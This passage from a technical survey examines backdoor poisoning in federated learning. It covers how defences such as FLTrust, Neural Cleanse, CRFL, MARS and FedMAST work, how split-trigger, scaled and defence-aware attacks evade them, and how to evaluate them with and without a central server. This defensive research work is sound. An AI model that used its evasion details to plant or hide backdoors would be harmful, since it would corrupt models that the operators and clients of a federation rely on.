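The formula also gives little assurance at noise levels that a large network can tolerate. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, λ is 4.8, so the noise on each parameter would be several times as large as a whole typical update. In a network with a million parameters, the total length of the noise is about the same as that of the update when λ is 0.001, which corresponds to an ε of about 4,800. That is far too large to guarantee anything useful, so any protection at that level depends on the noise's effect in practice.

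### Comparison with a trusted update

FLTrust assumes that the server has a small set of clean, labelled data. In each round, the server trains the shared model on this set and obtains its own update, u₀. It gives each client a trust score equal to the cosine similarity between u_i and u₀, or zero if the similarity is negative. It then rescales every client's update to the length of u₀ and averages them, weighted by trust score:

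result = Σ t_i (‖u₀‖/‖u_i‖) u_i / Σ t_i

where t_i is client i's trust score. Rescaling removes any advantage from a large update, and the score removes updates that point away from the server's. Unlike the rules that rely on a majority, FLTrust can in principle work when most clients are malicious.

If the server's own update in the example is (2, 2), FLTrust gives the malicious update, (10, −10), a trust score of zero because the two are at right angles. The result in the first column is then (1.95, 1.95). But the unusual client's update, (−6, 6), is also at right angles to the server's, so FLTrust excludes it too, whether or not there is an attacker.

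The defence's side effects depend on whether the server's data represent the clients' data. If the server's few hundred images include no examples of a rare class, an honest client that holds mainly that class may receive little or no trust.

### Searching for the trigger and repairing the model

Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning work on the finished model. They need clean data but not individual client updates, so an operator can use them after training with secure aggregation.

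Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger for each possible target label. It searches for a pattern p and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, and applies them to an image x:

x' = (1 − m) x + m p

For each label, the search minimises the model's error in assigning that label to x', plus a penalty on the size of the mask. A pattern that makes a clean model assign every image to a given class usually has to cover a large area. A backdoor lets a smaller pattern do this, so the mask for its target label should be unusually small.

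Suppose the masks for nine labels cover between 88 and 104 pixels and the tenth covers 16. The median is 95 and the typical deviation is 5, so the tenth label is a clear outlier. The operator can then put the reconstructed trigger on clean images, keep their true labels and train the model on them, so that it learns to ignore the pattern.

The method can miss a backdoor whose trigger is large or is not a fixed pattern. It can also wrongly flag a class that a small natural feature identifies. Repair uses only the operator's data, so the model may lose accuracy on kinds of input missing from that data.

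A reconstructed trigger may not match the attacker's. Lian and colleagues found that repair with Neural Cleanse suppressed both the complete trigger and its individual pieces. But when the pieces were in the corners of the image, the attack success rate after repair was 23.0 percentage points higher for the backdoor from split training than for the one trained on the complete trigger.

Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without searching for its trigger. The operator runs clean images through the network and records how active each unit in a late layer is. The operator then removes units one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data starts to fall, and briefly trains the remaining network on clean data. The method assumes that the backdoor uses units that stay inactive on clean images.

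If the main task and the backdoor use the same units, pruning cannot remove the backdoor without harming accuracy, so the final training has to remove it. Pruning may also remove units that look inactive on the operator's images but matter to clients with rare data, and a test on the operator's own data would not show that loss.

### Certified smoothing

None of the methods so far can guarantee that a backdoor has not affected a particular prediction. CRFL (certifiably robust federated learning) offers a limited guarantee. As Dao and colleagues describe it, the server clips the length of the shared model's whole parameter vector and adds noise to the model. After training, it creates many noisy copies of the final model, and the prediction for an input is the label that most copies output.

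A simplified case shows how a vote can guarantee that poisoning did not change the winning label. Suppose 87% of the noisy copies label an image "stop sign" and 9% label it "speed limit", and that poisoning could have moved the final model by at most half the standard deviation of the noise. Two normal distributions that close together overlap so much that no label's share can differ by more than 20 percentage points between them. Without poisoning, "stop sign" would therefore have had at least 67% and "speed limit" at most 29%, so "stop sign" would still have won. If poisoning could have moved the model by two standard deviations, the shares could differ by 68 points, so a different label could have won without poisoning.

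In CRFL's proof, the limit on how far poisoning can move the model depends on the number of malicious clients, the share of their data they poison, their scale factor and the trigger size. The proof covers larger attacks when there is more noise or a clearer majority. Honest training after the attack also helps, because each further round of noise makes the poisoned and unpoisoned models harder to tell apart.

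The certificate applies to one input at a time and only to attacks within the calculated limit. It guarantees that poisoning did not change the model's answer, but the answer may still be wrong. For example, a certified model can misclassify a triggered stop sign if an unpoisoned model would do the same. The limit also depends on quantities that an operator cannot observe and must assume, such as how many clients are malicious and how much they scale their updates. The certificate does not apply if the real attack exceeds the assumed one.

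A failed certificate is not evidence of a backdoor, because the calculation covers the worst case and the actual attack may be much weaker. The vote shares are estimated from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. The noise that makes the guarantee possible also affects ordinary inputs. More noise can extend the guarantee to larger attacks, but fewer copies then classify an image correctly. Every prediction also requires running all the copies.

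## Judging whether a defence works

A low attack success rate under a defence can have several causes. The defence may have kept the backdoor out, but the attack may also have been too weak to succeed anyway, or the defence may have stopped the model from learning. An evaluator can separate these explanations by working in this order:

1. Run the attack against plain averaging and confirm that it succeeds.
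2. Train with the defence and no attacker, and compare main-task accuracy with plain averaging on the same data split.
3. Run the attack against the defence, and measure accuracy and attack success in the same rounds.
4. If the defence rejects updates, count the malicious and honest updates it rejects, with and without an attacker present.
5. Repeat the tests with more uneven data and with more malicious clients.
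6. Test an attacker who knows how the defence works.

### Attacks that fail without a defence

In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, the split trigger succeeded on only 0.2% of FEMNIST images even under plain averaging. A paper that tested only this attack could truthfully report that every defence kept the success rate below 1%, although the attack also failed without a defence.

The fixed trigger is a better test on the same data, because it succeeded 65.2% of the time with no defence. Krum and RLR cut this to 0.2%, and the coordinate median cut it to 26.4%. But success rose to 85.6% under the trimmed mean, 98.3% under FoolsGold and 99.4% under RFA. A rule that reduces the influence of unusual updates can increase the success rate if the malicious updates are less unusual than many honest ones. Without the undefended run, a reader would see that RFA failed to stop the attack but not that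 it made the attack more successful.

Testing a defence against one successful attack is not enough, because it can stop one kind of attack and fail against another. The table compares two attacks on CIFAR-10 that use the same fixed trigger. In the repeated attack, malicious clients send unscaled updates whenever the server samples them. In the one-round attack, all the malicious clients send scaled updates in the same round.

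| Aggregation rule | Attack success, repeated | Attack success, one round |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Coordinate median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| RFA | 81.0% | 23.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100.0% |
| RLR | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |

Krum did better than the trimmed mean against the repeated attack but worse against the one-round attack, so an evaluator who ran only one attack would choose the defence that does worse against the other. Dao and colleagues attribute Krum's failure in the one-round attack to the scaled updates lying close together, which leads Krum to select one of them. A simpler explanation may be that there were no honest updates to select from. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious and a normal round included ten clients, so the malicious clients would have filled the attack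 round if it kept its usual size.

### What the defence costs when nobody attacks

The next table shows main-task accuracy on FEMNIST without an attacker, and the success rates of four attacks. A3FL optimises a small patch as the trigger, IBA generates a pattern for each image, and the edge-case attack uses rare natural inputs.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy, no attack | Fixed trigger | A3FL | Edge-case | IBA |
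|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 74.8% | 65.2% | 60.1% | 91.6% | 97.6% |
| Norm clipping | 73.3% | 66.9% | 64.7% | 93.8% | 98.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 70.8% | 85.6% | 86.2% | 93.0% | 99.9% |
| RFA | 68.9% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| Krum | 68.2% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Coordinate median | 54.1% | 26.4% | 53.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| RLR | 27.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 73.9% |
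| FoolsGold | 10.2% | 98.3% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 99.8% |

RLR is easily the best defence on attack success, holding three of these four attacks at or near zero, but its model gets only 27.9% of ordinary characters right, compared with 74.8% under plain averaging, so few operators could use it. FoolsGold fails on both attack success and accuracy. It may have too little history for each client, because the server samples 30 of 3,550 clients per round and each takes part only about once in 118 rounds. Krum is the most useful rule here against pixel patches, but it lowers accuracy by 6.6 points and does nothing against the edge-case attack.

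The accuracy and attack figures come from different runs. To measure accuracy, Dao and colleagues trained each model from scratch with the defence and no attacker. For the attack tests, they started with a model already trained with plain averaging, ran the defence for a warm-up period, and then began the attack. FoolsGold's 10.2% accuracy and 98.3% attack success therefore describe two different models. Their attack tables also omit main-task accuracy, so readers can't tell how accurate the RLR model was while the attacks were failing.

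Training from scratch is a hard test for RLR in particular. Switching RLR on only near convergence, as Ozdayi and colleagues recommend, might reduce accuracy much less. An evaluation should run the defence as an operator would and take both measurements from that run.

### A low average with a 100% peak

RLR also looks good on CIFAR-10 if the evaluator reports only the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. For the edge-case attack, that average was 2.8%, but the peak was 100% and the backdoor lasted 133 rounds after the attack stopped.

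These figures are compatible. An average of 2.8% over 30 rounds adds up to 84 percentage points, so success can't have exceeded 50% in more than one of them. The peak is the highest value from any round of the experiment, including those after the attack, so attack success must have risen again later, when only honest clients were training. The fixed trigger's lifespan was 97 rounds.

Under RLR, all five attacks that Dao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 reached a peak attack success rate of exactly 100%, possibly because the model sometimes collapsed and gave every image the target label. Its main-task accuracy in the same rounds would show whether this happened, as would its predictions for the same images without the trigger. Either way, an operator who stopped training at one of these peaks would have deployed a model that gave the target label to every test image with the trigger.

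### Counting rejected updates

For defences that reject updates, evaluators should report the false positive rate and two further measurements:

precision = rejected malicious updates / all rejected updates

recall = rejected malicious updates / all malicious updates

Recall is 1 minus the acceptance rate, so a paper needs to report only one of them.

False positives can seem harmless when given as percentages, so the table shows how many honest updates six filters rejected on FEMNIST, in rounds with 30 clients and no attacker. FLDetector predicts each client's update from its earlier ones and flags clients whose updates deviate from the prediction. RFLBAT compresses updates to a few dimensions before clustering them. BackdoorIndicator plants a harmless test task in the shared model and uses that task to check the models that clients return.

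| Filter | False positive rate | Honest updates rejected, of 30 | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 0.0% | 0 | 72.5% |
| FLDetector | 5% | 1.5 | 74.1% |
| RFLBAT | 7.7% | 2.3 | 70.7% |
| DeepSight | 25.6% | 7.7 | 73.7% |
| FLAME | 39.3% | 11.8 | 72.6% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 99.1% | 29.7 | 61.3% |

FLAME rejects about 12 honest updates in every round in which nobody attacks. Its accuracy is still 72.6%, only 2.2 points below the 74.8% of plain averaging, and FLAME may not have caused even that gap. In this experiment, Dao and colleagues set Multi-Krum to reject exactly as many updates as were malicious in each round. With no malicious updates, it kept every update, which makes it the same as plain averaging, but its accuracy was 72.5%. A difference of about two points can therefore arise between runs even when no updates are rejected.

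Excluding 12 clients per round barely lowers overall accuracy, because the model can still learn most of what it needs from the remaining 18. It may perform much worse for the clients the server keeps excluding, but only a test on those clients' own data would show this.

Multi-Krum's perfect false positive rate has no practical meaning, because no real server knows the number of malicious updates.

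A filter's precision has to be compared with that of random rejection. About 3 of the 30 clients in a FEMNIST round are malicious, so rejecting updates at random would give a precision of 10%. Against the fixed trigger, FLAME had 13.5% precision and 69.4% recall, so it removed about 2 malicious updates and 13 honest ones per round. DeepSight, with 58.1% precision and 93.7% recall, removed nearly 3 malicious updates and only 2 honest ones. In rounds without an attacker, however, it rejected nearly 8 honest updates, so an evaluator who measured false positives only during attacks would have greatly underestimated them.

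A defence can also achieve high recall by rejecting almost every update. BackdoorIndicator caught every malicious update from the split-trigger attack on CIFAR-10 and held attack success to 2.1%, but its precision was 13.7%. A server that rejected all ten updates in every attacked round would have had 100% recall and about 15% precision. Attack success was therefore probably low because the model had almost stopped learning.

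The same filter did far better in *MARS*. Against model replacement on CIFAR-10, it rejected 97.5% of malicious updates and no honest ones. Model replacement scales up the malicious updates, which makes them easier to detect, but the gap between the two results is so large that differences in settings or code may also have contributed. Either result may therefore not hold for other implementations of the filter.

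Good detection does not guarantee low attack success, either. BackdoorIndicator rejected 99.3% of the malicious updates in the IBA attack on CIFAR-10, but attack success was still 100%. Since so few malicious updates got through, the cause is probably IBA's trigger itself, which can fool even a clean model. For the two best filters, Dao and colleagues' table contradicts their statement that detection fell to near-random levels against IBA and A3FL. Multi-Krum, for example, rejected 81.8% of the IBA updates.

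The description of Multi-Krum as the best detector holds only for CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST, it rejected 26.3% of malicious updates from the fixed-trigger attack and 0.2% of those from IBA. Rejecting updates at random would have caught about 10%, so the IBA updates must have looked more typical than most honest ones.

### Testing pieces and repaired models

A model trained on separate pieces of a trigger often responds to a single piece, so a low success rate for the complete trigger does not prove that a defence has stopped every piece.

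Lian and colleagues examined 15 papers published from 2021 to 2025. None of the papers tested single pieces of the trigger. Only one deliberately included a complete-trigger attack with the same number of attackers, and three others happened to have one in their set-up.

These papers also use the name "distributed backdoor attack" for very different attacks. Malicious clients make up 10% of the federation in the paper on RLR (4 of 40), 40% in the one on BackdoorIndicator, and 60% in the one on FedGame (6 of 10). A claim that a defence stops this attack therefore means little until the reader knows which version was tested.

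Lian and colleagues then ran their own test of trigger pieces on finished models. They trained 30 CIFAR-10 models in which four attackers had planted either the complete trigger or one piece each. They tried three repairs on each model, using 100 clean images: fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further on those images. The table gives the success rate of the complete trigger, averaged over five seeds.

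| Network, layout and attack | Before repair | Fine-pruning | Fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse | Best piece after Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, compact, complete | 87.0% | 85.6% | 86.0% | 20.9% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-18, compact, split | 86.4% | 85.9% | 86.4% | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| ResNet-18, corners, complete | 85.7% | 85.9% | 86.6% | 35.4% | 4.0% |
| ResNet-18, corners, split | 92.7% | 92.3% | 92.7% | 58.4% | 11.2% |
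| VGG-11, compact, complete | 81.1% | 83.3% | 83.2% | 27.7% | 5.0% |
| VGG-11, compact, split | 75.4% | 80.2% | 80.4% | 19.0% | 23.3% |

Fine-pruning and fine-tuning left the backdoor practically intact and lowered main-task accuracy by about five points. Pruning was supposed to stop once accuracy had dropped by one point, and fine-tuning alone lowered accuracy as much, so most of the loss probably came from further training on only 100 images. Both methods might work better with more clean data.

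Neural Cleanse weakened every backdoor but lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. It was least effective against the split trigger with pieces in the corners, where the complete trigger still succeeded more than half the time. An evaluator who tested only the original compact layout would have concluded that Neural Cleanse works better against split triggers than against complete ones, which is false when the pieces are in the corners.

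Lian and colleagues tested whether a repair could disable the complete trigger but leave a piece of it working. They looked for repaired models in which the complete trigger succeeded on less than 20% of images while a piece still succeeded on 50% or more, and found none. The VGG-11 models came closest, with their most effective piece succeeding on 23.3% of images and the complete trigger on 19.0%. For these models, the usual test with the complete trigger would have slightly understated what remained of the backdoor.

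### Two recent defences

*MARS* proposes a defence of the same name that inspects each client's model for neurons that could react strongly to a trigger. The paper defines a neuron's backdoor energy as how much its output changes when the trigger appears. The server can't measure this directly because it has neither the trigger nor clean images, so MARS calculates a substitute from the model's parameters alone.

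The substitute is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which part of a network can magnify a change in its input. A neuron that computes 3a + 4b has a Lipschitz constant of 5, because a change of length 1 in (a, b) can alter its output by at most 5. The paper proves that

backdoor energy ≤ L × E × D

where L is the neuron's own Lipschitz constant, E is the product of the constants of all earlier layers, and D is the average size of the change that the trigger makes to an image. E and D are the same for all neurons in one layer of one model, so MARS drops them and keeps L.

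The proof does not fully justify the method, because MARS compares the models of different clients and E can differ between them. An upper bound also shows only how strongly a neuron could react, not how strongly it does. The case for MARS therefore depends on its experiments.

For each model, MARS collects the highest 5% of values from every layer into a list. It compares the lists by Wasserstein distance, which for lists of equal length is the average gap between their sorted values. The paper's example has two backdoored models with the lists (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (5, 5, 3, 2, 2) and a clean one with (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The backdoored models are 0.4 apart, and they are 2.0 and 2.4 from the clean model. Ordinary distance would place the first backdoored model closer to the clean one than to the other backdoored one, because it compares the values position by position.

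MARS then divides the models into two clusters. If the clusters are very close together, it accepts every model. Otherwise, it accepts the cluster with the lower values, even if that cluster is smaller.

FedMAST, the defence proposed by Subramanian and colleagues, combines many weaker signs. It describes each update by 22 features, such as its length, its direction, and how the change is spread over the network's layers. It then measures how far each feature lies from the round's median, in units of the typical deviation. Three checks use these scores:

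- The round check looks for features that are unusual compared with the other updates in the same round.
- The pair check combines two features that an attacker would find hard to disguise together. If they lie 2.5 units out each, the combined score is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5.
- The history check compares the update with ones that the server accepted in earlier rounds.

FedMAST normally rejects an update that fails at least two checks. It also tracks slow, consistent changes in each client's updates and can reject a client for these changes alone. If a round as a whole looks suspicious, the server takes the coordinate median of the accepted updates instead of their average, and does not add those updates to its history.

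### Varying the data and the number of attackers

A defence can work when data is evenly distributed across clients but fail when the distribution is more realistic. In *MARS*, FLAME stopped 3DFed, an attack built to evade detection, when clients' data were nearly alike (α = 10). At α = 0.9, where the data differed more, the attack succeeded against FLAME on 97.5% of triggered images, and it did about as well at 0.5 and 0.2. The MARS defence rejected all malicious updates and no honest ones at every value of α tested, with accuracy between 83.3% and 85.3%.

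FedMAST also kept attack success low as the data became more uneven, but it rejected many honest updates. Subramanian and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against LGA, an attack that aligns malicious updates with honest ones layer by layer. For α between 0.3 and 0.7, attack success was 1.7% to 2.2% and the false positive rate was 24% to 29%.

Tests should also vary the number of attackers, since many defences assume an honest majority. MARS still had a perfect detection record with up to 95% of clients malicious. At 95%, only about one update per round was honest, yet accuracy fell only from 85.3% to 83.0%. Against FedMAST, LGA's average success rate was 1.3% with one malicious client among ten per round, 3.1% with three and 8.2% with five. With five, the rate in the final round was 14.3%, so the average again understates the attack's success against the model an operator would deploy.

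### Attackers who know the defence

A defence usually does well against attacks that predate it, because nobody designed them to avoid it. A stricter test gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence and lets it also minimise the signals the defence uses to detect attacks. The evaluator should keep putting more effort into this attack until either the defence or the backdoor fails.

*MARS* includes such a test, with attackers who train their models to have low backdoor energy. Weak pressure to lower it made no difference. Under stronger pressure, the malicious models had lower values than the honest ones, so MARS accepted all of them and rejected at least 97.5% of the honest updates. Accuracy was 10.0% and attack success 100%, as in a collapsed model that always gives the target label. An operator with test data would notice this damage.

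The paper fixes this by having the server accept the larger cluster instead of the one with lower values. The modified version rejected every malicious update in the same tests, but it relies on an honest majority, which the original was meant to do without. No version of MARS in the paper therefore both works with 95% of clients malicious, as the original did, and resists informed attackers, as the modified version did.

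Subramanian and colleagues built an attack in which the attacker knows which features FedMAST examines and estimates what honest updates look like. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time under plain averaging and 26.2% under FLAME. FedMAST rejected all of its updates, leaving attack success at 1.0%. The attack did not directly target the record FedMAST keeps of slow changes in each client, and Subramanian and colleagues leave that test for future work. The record is important, because LGA's success rate rose from 1.2% to 24.1% without it.

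### What the two evaluations leave out

The attack success rates in *MARS* include test images that belong to the target class. A clean CIFAR-10 model therefore scores about 9%, so the 9.9% measured with MARS against 3DFed means the defence was almost complete. On IMDB, a two-class set of film reviews, the rate was 57.9% with MARS and 56.9% for an unattacked model. MARS had removed almost all of the attack's effect, but a reader who saw only the 57.9% would think it had failed.

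The paper reports many 100% detection rates, but it used one fixed random seed and so gives no estimate of how much those rates vary between runs. Exactly 4 of the 20 clients in each round of the main experiments were malicious, and none of the paper's attacks splits a trigger among clients.

FedMAST's main results cover six attacks, with attack success between 0.9% and 2.6%. They do not include the same attacks under plain averaging. The attacks succeeded at least 85% of the time under the other defences tested, which suggests that they work, but some defences strengthen an attack. The main results also do not include a run without an attacker, so it is unclear how much FedMAST reduces performance in normal operation. The ± values beside each result describe variation over the last 100 rounds, not between seeds.

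Subramanian and colleagues measured the split-trigger attack only with the assembled trigger, not with its separate pieces. The omission hardly matters here because FedMAST rejected every malicious update, so no piece could have reached the model.

A more serious limitation is that the main experiments gave FedMAST a history of 50 rounds known to be free of attacks, which a real operator may not have. In one test without this history, the attack began in the first round. FedMAST accepted the malicious updates in rounds 1 and 2, when attack success reached about 20%, and then rejected all 98 that followed. That test used scaled updates, which are more conspicuous than some other attacks, so it is unknown whether FedMAST would recover as well from a subtler one.

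False positives matter as much as attacks when judging a defence. Over the six experiments, FedMAST rejected 13.5% of honest updates, but the rejections were concentrated on a few clients, five of which had 69.2% of their updates rejected. In the LGA experiment, the clients it rejected most often had a mix of classes much like everyone else's, so an operator could not have predicted which clients would be affected. Main-task accuracy in that experiment fell only slightly, from 95.7% before the attack to 95.3% at the end. The results do not include accuracy on those clients' own data, which would show whether the rejections harmed them.

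### Combined scores

To rank defences, *MARS* combines four measures into one score:

score = [ accuracy + (100 − attack success) + recall + (100 − false positive rate) ] / 4

with all values in percent. Giving each measure the same weight may look neutral, but it is as much a choice as any other. The table compares two invented defences under two sets of weights.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
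| Main-task accuracy | 90% | 84% |
| Attack success rate | 30% | 2% |
| Recall | 70% | 98% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 40% |
| Score with equal weights | 82.5 | 85.0 |
| Score with weights of 40%, 20%, 10% and 30% | 87.0 | 81.0 |

Defence B scores higher when the four measures have equal weights, but Defence A scores higher if accuracy counts for 40% of the score, attack success for 20%, recall for 10% and false positives for 30%. A group of hospitals that wants the model to learn from every member might prefer these weights. Equal weights also favour B because attack success and recall largely measure the same thing, so stopping the attack counts twice.

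The score can rank using no defence above using one. Against 3DFed on CIFAR-10, plain averaging scored 46.9 and FLAME 33.1, although attack success was about 97% in both cases. Plain averaging cannot reject any updates, so it never rejects an honest one, and this gave it a quarter of the maximum score. FedCLP prunes clients' models instead of rejecting them, so it has no recall or false positive rate, and the paper averages only its other two measures. Its score of 80.9 is therefore not comparable with the 93.8 for MARS, which would have scored 87.6 on those two measures alone.

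Setting a limit for each measure avoids these problems. If an operator can tolerate at most 5% attack success and a 10% false positive rate, neither invented defence is acceptable, whatever the weights.

### What deployed platforms offer

Most of the industrial platforms surveyed by Chen and colleagues have no listed defence against poisoning, so few operators can yet choose among these defences. For users of those platforms, the results for plain averaging are the most relevant unless they add a defence themselves.

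Secure aggregation narrows the choice further by ruling out MARS, FedMAST and the older filters that read individual updates. RFA and Neural Cleanse can still be used, but RFA made the fixed trigger more successful on FEMNIST, and Neural Cleanse needs clean data and reduces accuracy.

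## Measuring without a central server, with split features, and on language models

Main-task accuracy and attack success rate, as defined so far, apply to one shared model that labels each input from a fixed list. In a network without a server, each member has its own model. When organisations hold different features of the same people, no attacker can put a trigger on a complete input. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of words or writes a whole answer.

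### Every peer has its own model

Each client, or peer, averages its model only with its neighbours' models, so a backdoor reaches the attacker's neighbours first and can reach other peers only through them.

For example, each peer in a ring of 20 might give equal weight to its own model and its two neighbours' models. One parameter starts at 0 everywhere, but a malicious peer sends the value 27 in every round. If local training leaves the parameter alone, the attacker's direct neighbours hold 9 after one round, 12 after two and 14 after three. Peers two steps away hold 0, 3 and 5, and peers three steps away hold 0, 0 and 1. In a real network, honest training also pulls the parameter back at every step, so the attacker's influence may never spread far.

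Let S_i be the attack success rate on honest peer i's model and h the number of honest peers. The usual summary is the mean:

mean attack success = (1/h) Σ S_i

The worst-peer figures are the highest S_i and the lowest main-task accuracy among honest peers. Reporting by distance gives a separate mean for peers one step from the nearest attacker, two steps away, and so on. Invented results for the ring of 20 show why the overall mean is not enough.

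| Steps from the attacker | Honest peers | Main-task accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 91% | 90% |
| 2 | 2 | 92% | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 92% | 5% |
| 4 or more | 13 | 92% | 1% |

The trigger works nine times out of ten on two peers' models, but the attack looks weak on average, with a mean attack success of 13.3% and a mean accuracy of 91.9%. The mean attack success would be the same if all 19 honest peers had a rate of 13.3%, but then none of them would have a reliable backdoor.

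The mean also depends on whether it includes the attacker's own model. If that model responds to the trigger every time, counting it raises the mean to 17.7%. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) averages both measures "across all participants", which could include the malicious ones. Evaluators should exclude malicious participants because their models don't need protection.

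*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) reports the highest error rate and the highest attack success rate among honest clients. These two figures can come from different clients. One client may have a poor model because few neighbours help to train it, while another has an accurate model with a backdoor. Listing both measures for every client would show whether the two figures come from the same one.

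A maximum is also sensitive to chance. Suppose 19 peers all have a true attack success rate of 10%, and each tests its model on 100 of its own images. Each estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the highest of the 19 will typically be about 15% or 16%. Testing every model on the same large set reduces this error.

Distance from the attacker also matters in real experiments. In *Your Neighbors Know* (2026), one attacker joined a network of 16 peers training on CIFAR-10, each with three neighbours. The backdoor reached the attacker's direct neighbours first, and the attack success rate on their models rose above 80%.

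### Where the attackers sit

In a federation with a server, every client is one step from the shared model, so it makes no difference which clients are malicious. Without a server, a well-connected attacker can reach more peers.

Syros and colleagues tested this with 60 peers, three of them malicious, on handwritten digits. Each malicious peer added the trigger to half of its data and multiplied its updates by 10. The researchers compared random positions with several kinds of well-connected position, and measured attack success when the models reached a given accuracy. At 90% and 93% accuracy, attackers in well-connected positions were generally about twice as successful as randomly placed ones. At 97%, attacks from every placement were highly successful. Position therefore mostly affected how quickly the backdoor spread, and a single measurement at the end of training would not have shown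 the difference.

They also concluded that scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many connections, are the most vulnerable. The comparison does not isolate the effect of hubs, because the scale-free network also had more connections (576) than the small-world (360) and random (166) networks. The scale-free network also had not exceeded 95% accuracy after 200 rounds. When a network learns more slowly, attackers have more rounds before it reaches the accuracy at which the evaluator measures success.

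*Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) kept the average number of connections at about four to five. It trained 50 peers on MNIST for 30 rounds, with five attackers using a white square as the trigger. The table gives mean attack success on honest peers over five seeds. The last column gives results for attacker positions chosen by calculating how far the attackers' influence would spread.

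| Network | Random positions | Most connections | Greatest calculated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-connected core with a sparse periphery | 17.0% | 50.4% | 60.6% |
| Scale-free | 19.7% | 49.6% | 59.5% |
| Groups of five, evenly linked | 41.4% | 39.1% | 45.3% |

Placement matters most where some peers have many more connections than others. In the evenly linked network, the results for the three placements differ by at most about six points.

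A defence can also look strong because the attackers are poorly placed in the network. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* introduced BALANCE, in which each peer accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to the peer's own. Gabrielli and Tolomei ran their backdoor against BALANCE with 20 peers, four of them malicious. With the attackers in the positions used in the original evaluation, mean attack success was 39.2% on a random network and 16.0% on a ring. When they moved only the attackers, it rose to 99.8% and 82.4%. They report main-task accuracy only for a different attack, so a collapsed model could also explain the 99.8%.

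Papers usually differ in where they place the attackers. Gabrielli and Tolomei list evaluations that place them at random, in positions picked by hand, or in the last places on the list of clients. An evaluation of a defence should include many random placements and at least one chosen to do damage.

### Splitting a trigger across a network

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *DBA-DFL*, brought the distributed backdoor attack to networks without a server. In their first comparison, on CIFAR-10, the split trigger was much less successful when attackers were placed unevenly over the network than when they were spread evenly. They plot the two curves without giving final values, and suggest that honest training cancels a distant attacker's contribution before it arrives. Distance may weaken a split trigger more than a complete one, because a peer far from one attacker may never learn that attacker's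 piece of the trigger.

Their main experiments had 40 clients, ten of them chosen at random to be malicious. They compared the complete trigger, the split trigger and their own version, which divides the attackers into three groups by location and gives each group a full set of pieces. All three used the same total number of trigger pixels. The table shows average attack success on a ring. Swift and DSGD are peer-to-peer training methods, and FLIP and FedGame are defences that the clients run themselves.

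| Training and defence | Split | Complete | Split within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift, none | 65.6% | 78.2% | 80.1% |
| Swift, FLIP | 43.1% | 69.9% | 78.3% |
| Swift, FedGame | 58.7% | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| DSGD, none | 71.2% | 76.4% | 83.1% |
| DSGD, FLIP | 67.9% | 68.8% | 78.7% |
| DSGD, FedGame | 64.6% | 64.7% | 80.5% |

The complete trigger beat the ordinary split in every row, though by less than a point in two of them. Xie and colleagues found the opposite with a server, but the comparison here may not be fair either. The description of the experiment omits the number of clients that carried the complete trigger, so readers cannot follow Lian and colleagues' recommendation to separate the effect of splitting the trigger from that of adding attackers.

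Grouping the attackers helped in every row, but location may not be the reason. Liu and colleagues also reassigned the pieces at random within each group in every round, so each attacker eventually trained on all of them. Testing an ungrouped attack with the same random reassignment would show how much grouping contributes.

The paper's argument is about distance, but these results are averages over clients, so they do not show whether the clients far from any attacker were safe. The tables also leave out main-task accuracy.

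### Defences without a server

A defence that works on a server may fail when each peer runs it on only a few neighbours. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federated learning without a server, reports the accuracy of the worst-performing peer, the attack success rate, and how long the backdoor lasts. In one comparison, 15% of clients were malicious and used the *Neurotoxin* attack on human activity data. With a server, Multi-Krum, FLAME and SPP kept attack success between 16% and 21%. Without a server, attack success was close to 100% against SPP, DeepSight, and clipping with weak noise. Average accuracy remained acceptable, so an operator who monitored only that would not have noticed the attack.

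Syros and colleagues found that the trimmed mean did not stop their attack when each peer dropped the single highest and lowest value. Clipping all updates to a norm of at most 0.25 cut attack success from 100% to 40%, but it also lowered accuracy a lot. They then clipped neighbours' updates at 0.1 and each peer's own update at 1. With 10% of peers malicious, attack success after 200 rounds was 0% and accuracy was 96%.

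Unlike a server, a peer has an update of its own that it can trust. But clipping limits what it learns from its neighbours. On CIFAR-10, tighter bounds lowered accuracy more, and Syros and colleagues left clipping off at the start because the peers' models needed about 50 rounds to become similar enough to improve together. They did not test an attacker who knew about the two bounds.

### When organisations hold different features

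In vertical federated learning, several organisations hold different information about the same people. An insurer might want to predict risk from its own records, a wearable maker's activity data and a clinic's health data. The insurer has the labels and is called the active party, while the other two are called passive parties. Each passive party runs its data through its own network and sends the insurer an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its information about a person. The insurer's network combines the embeddings into a prediction.

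A malicious wearable maker can alter its embedding during training and whenever the insurer asks for a prediction. It may never handle anything like an image with a sticker, so the evaluator has to apply the trigger only to one party's contribution. The insurer also can't exclude a suspect, because the combined model needs every party's embedding.

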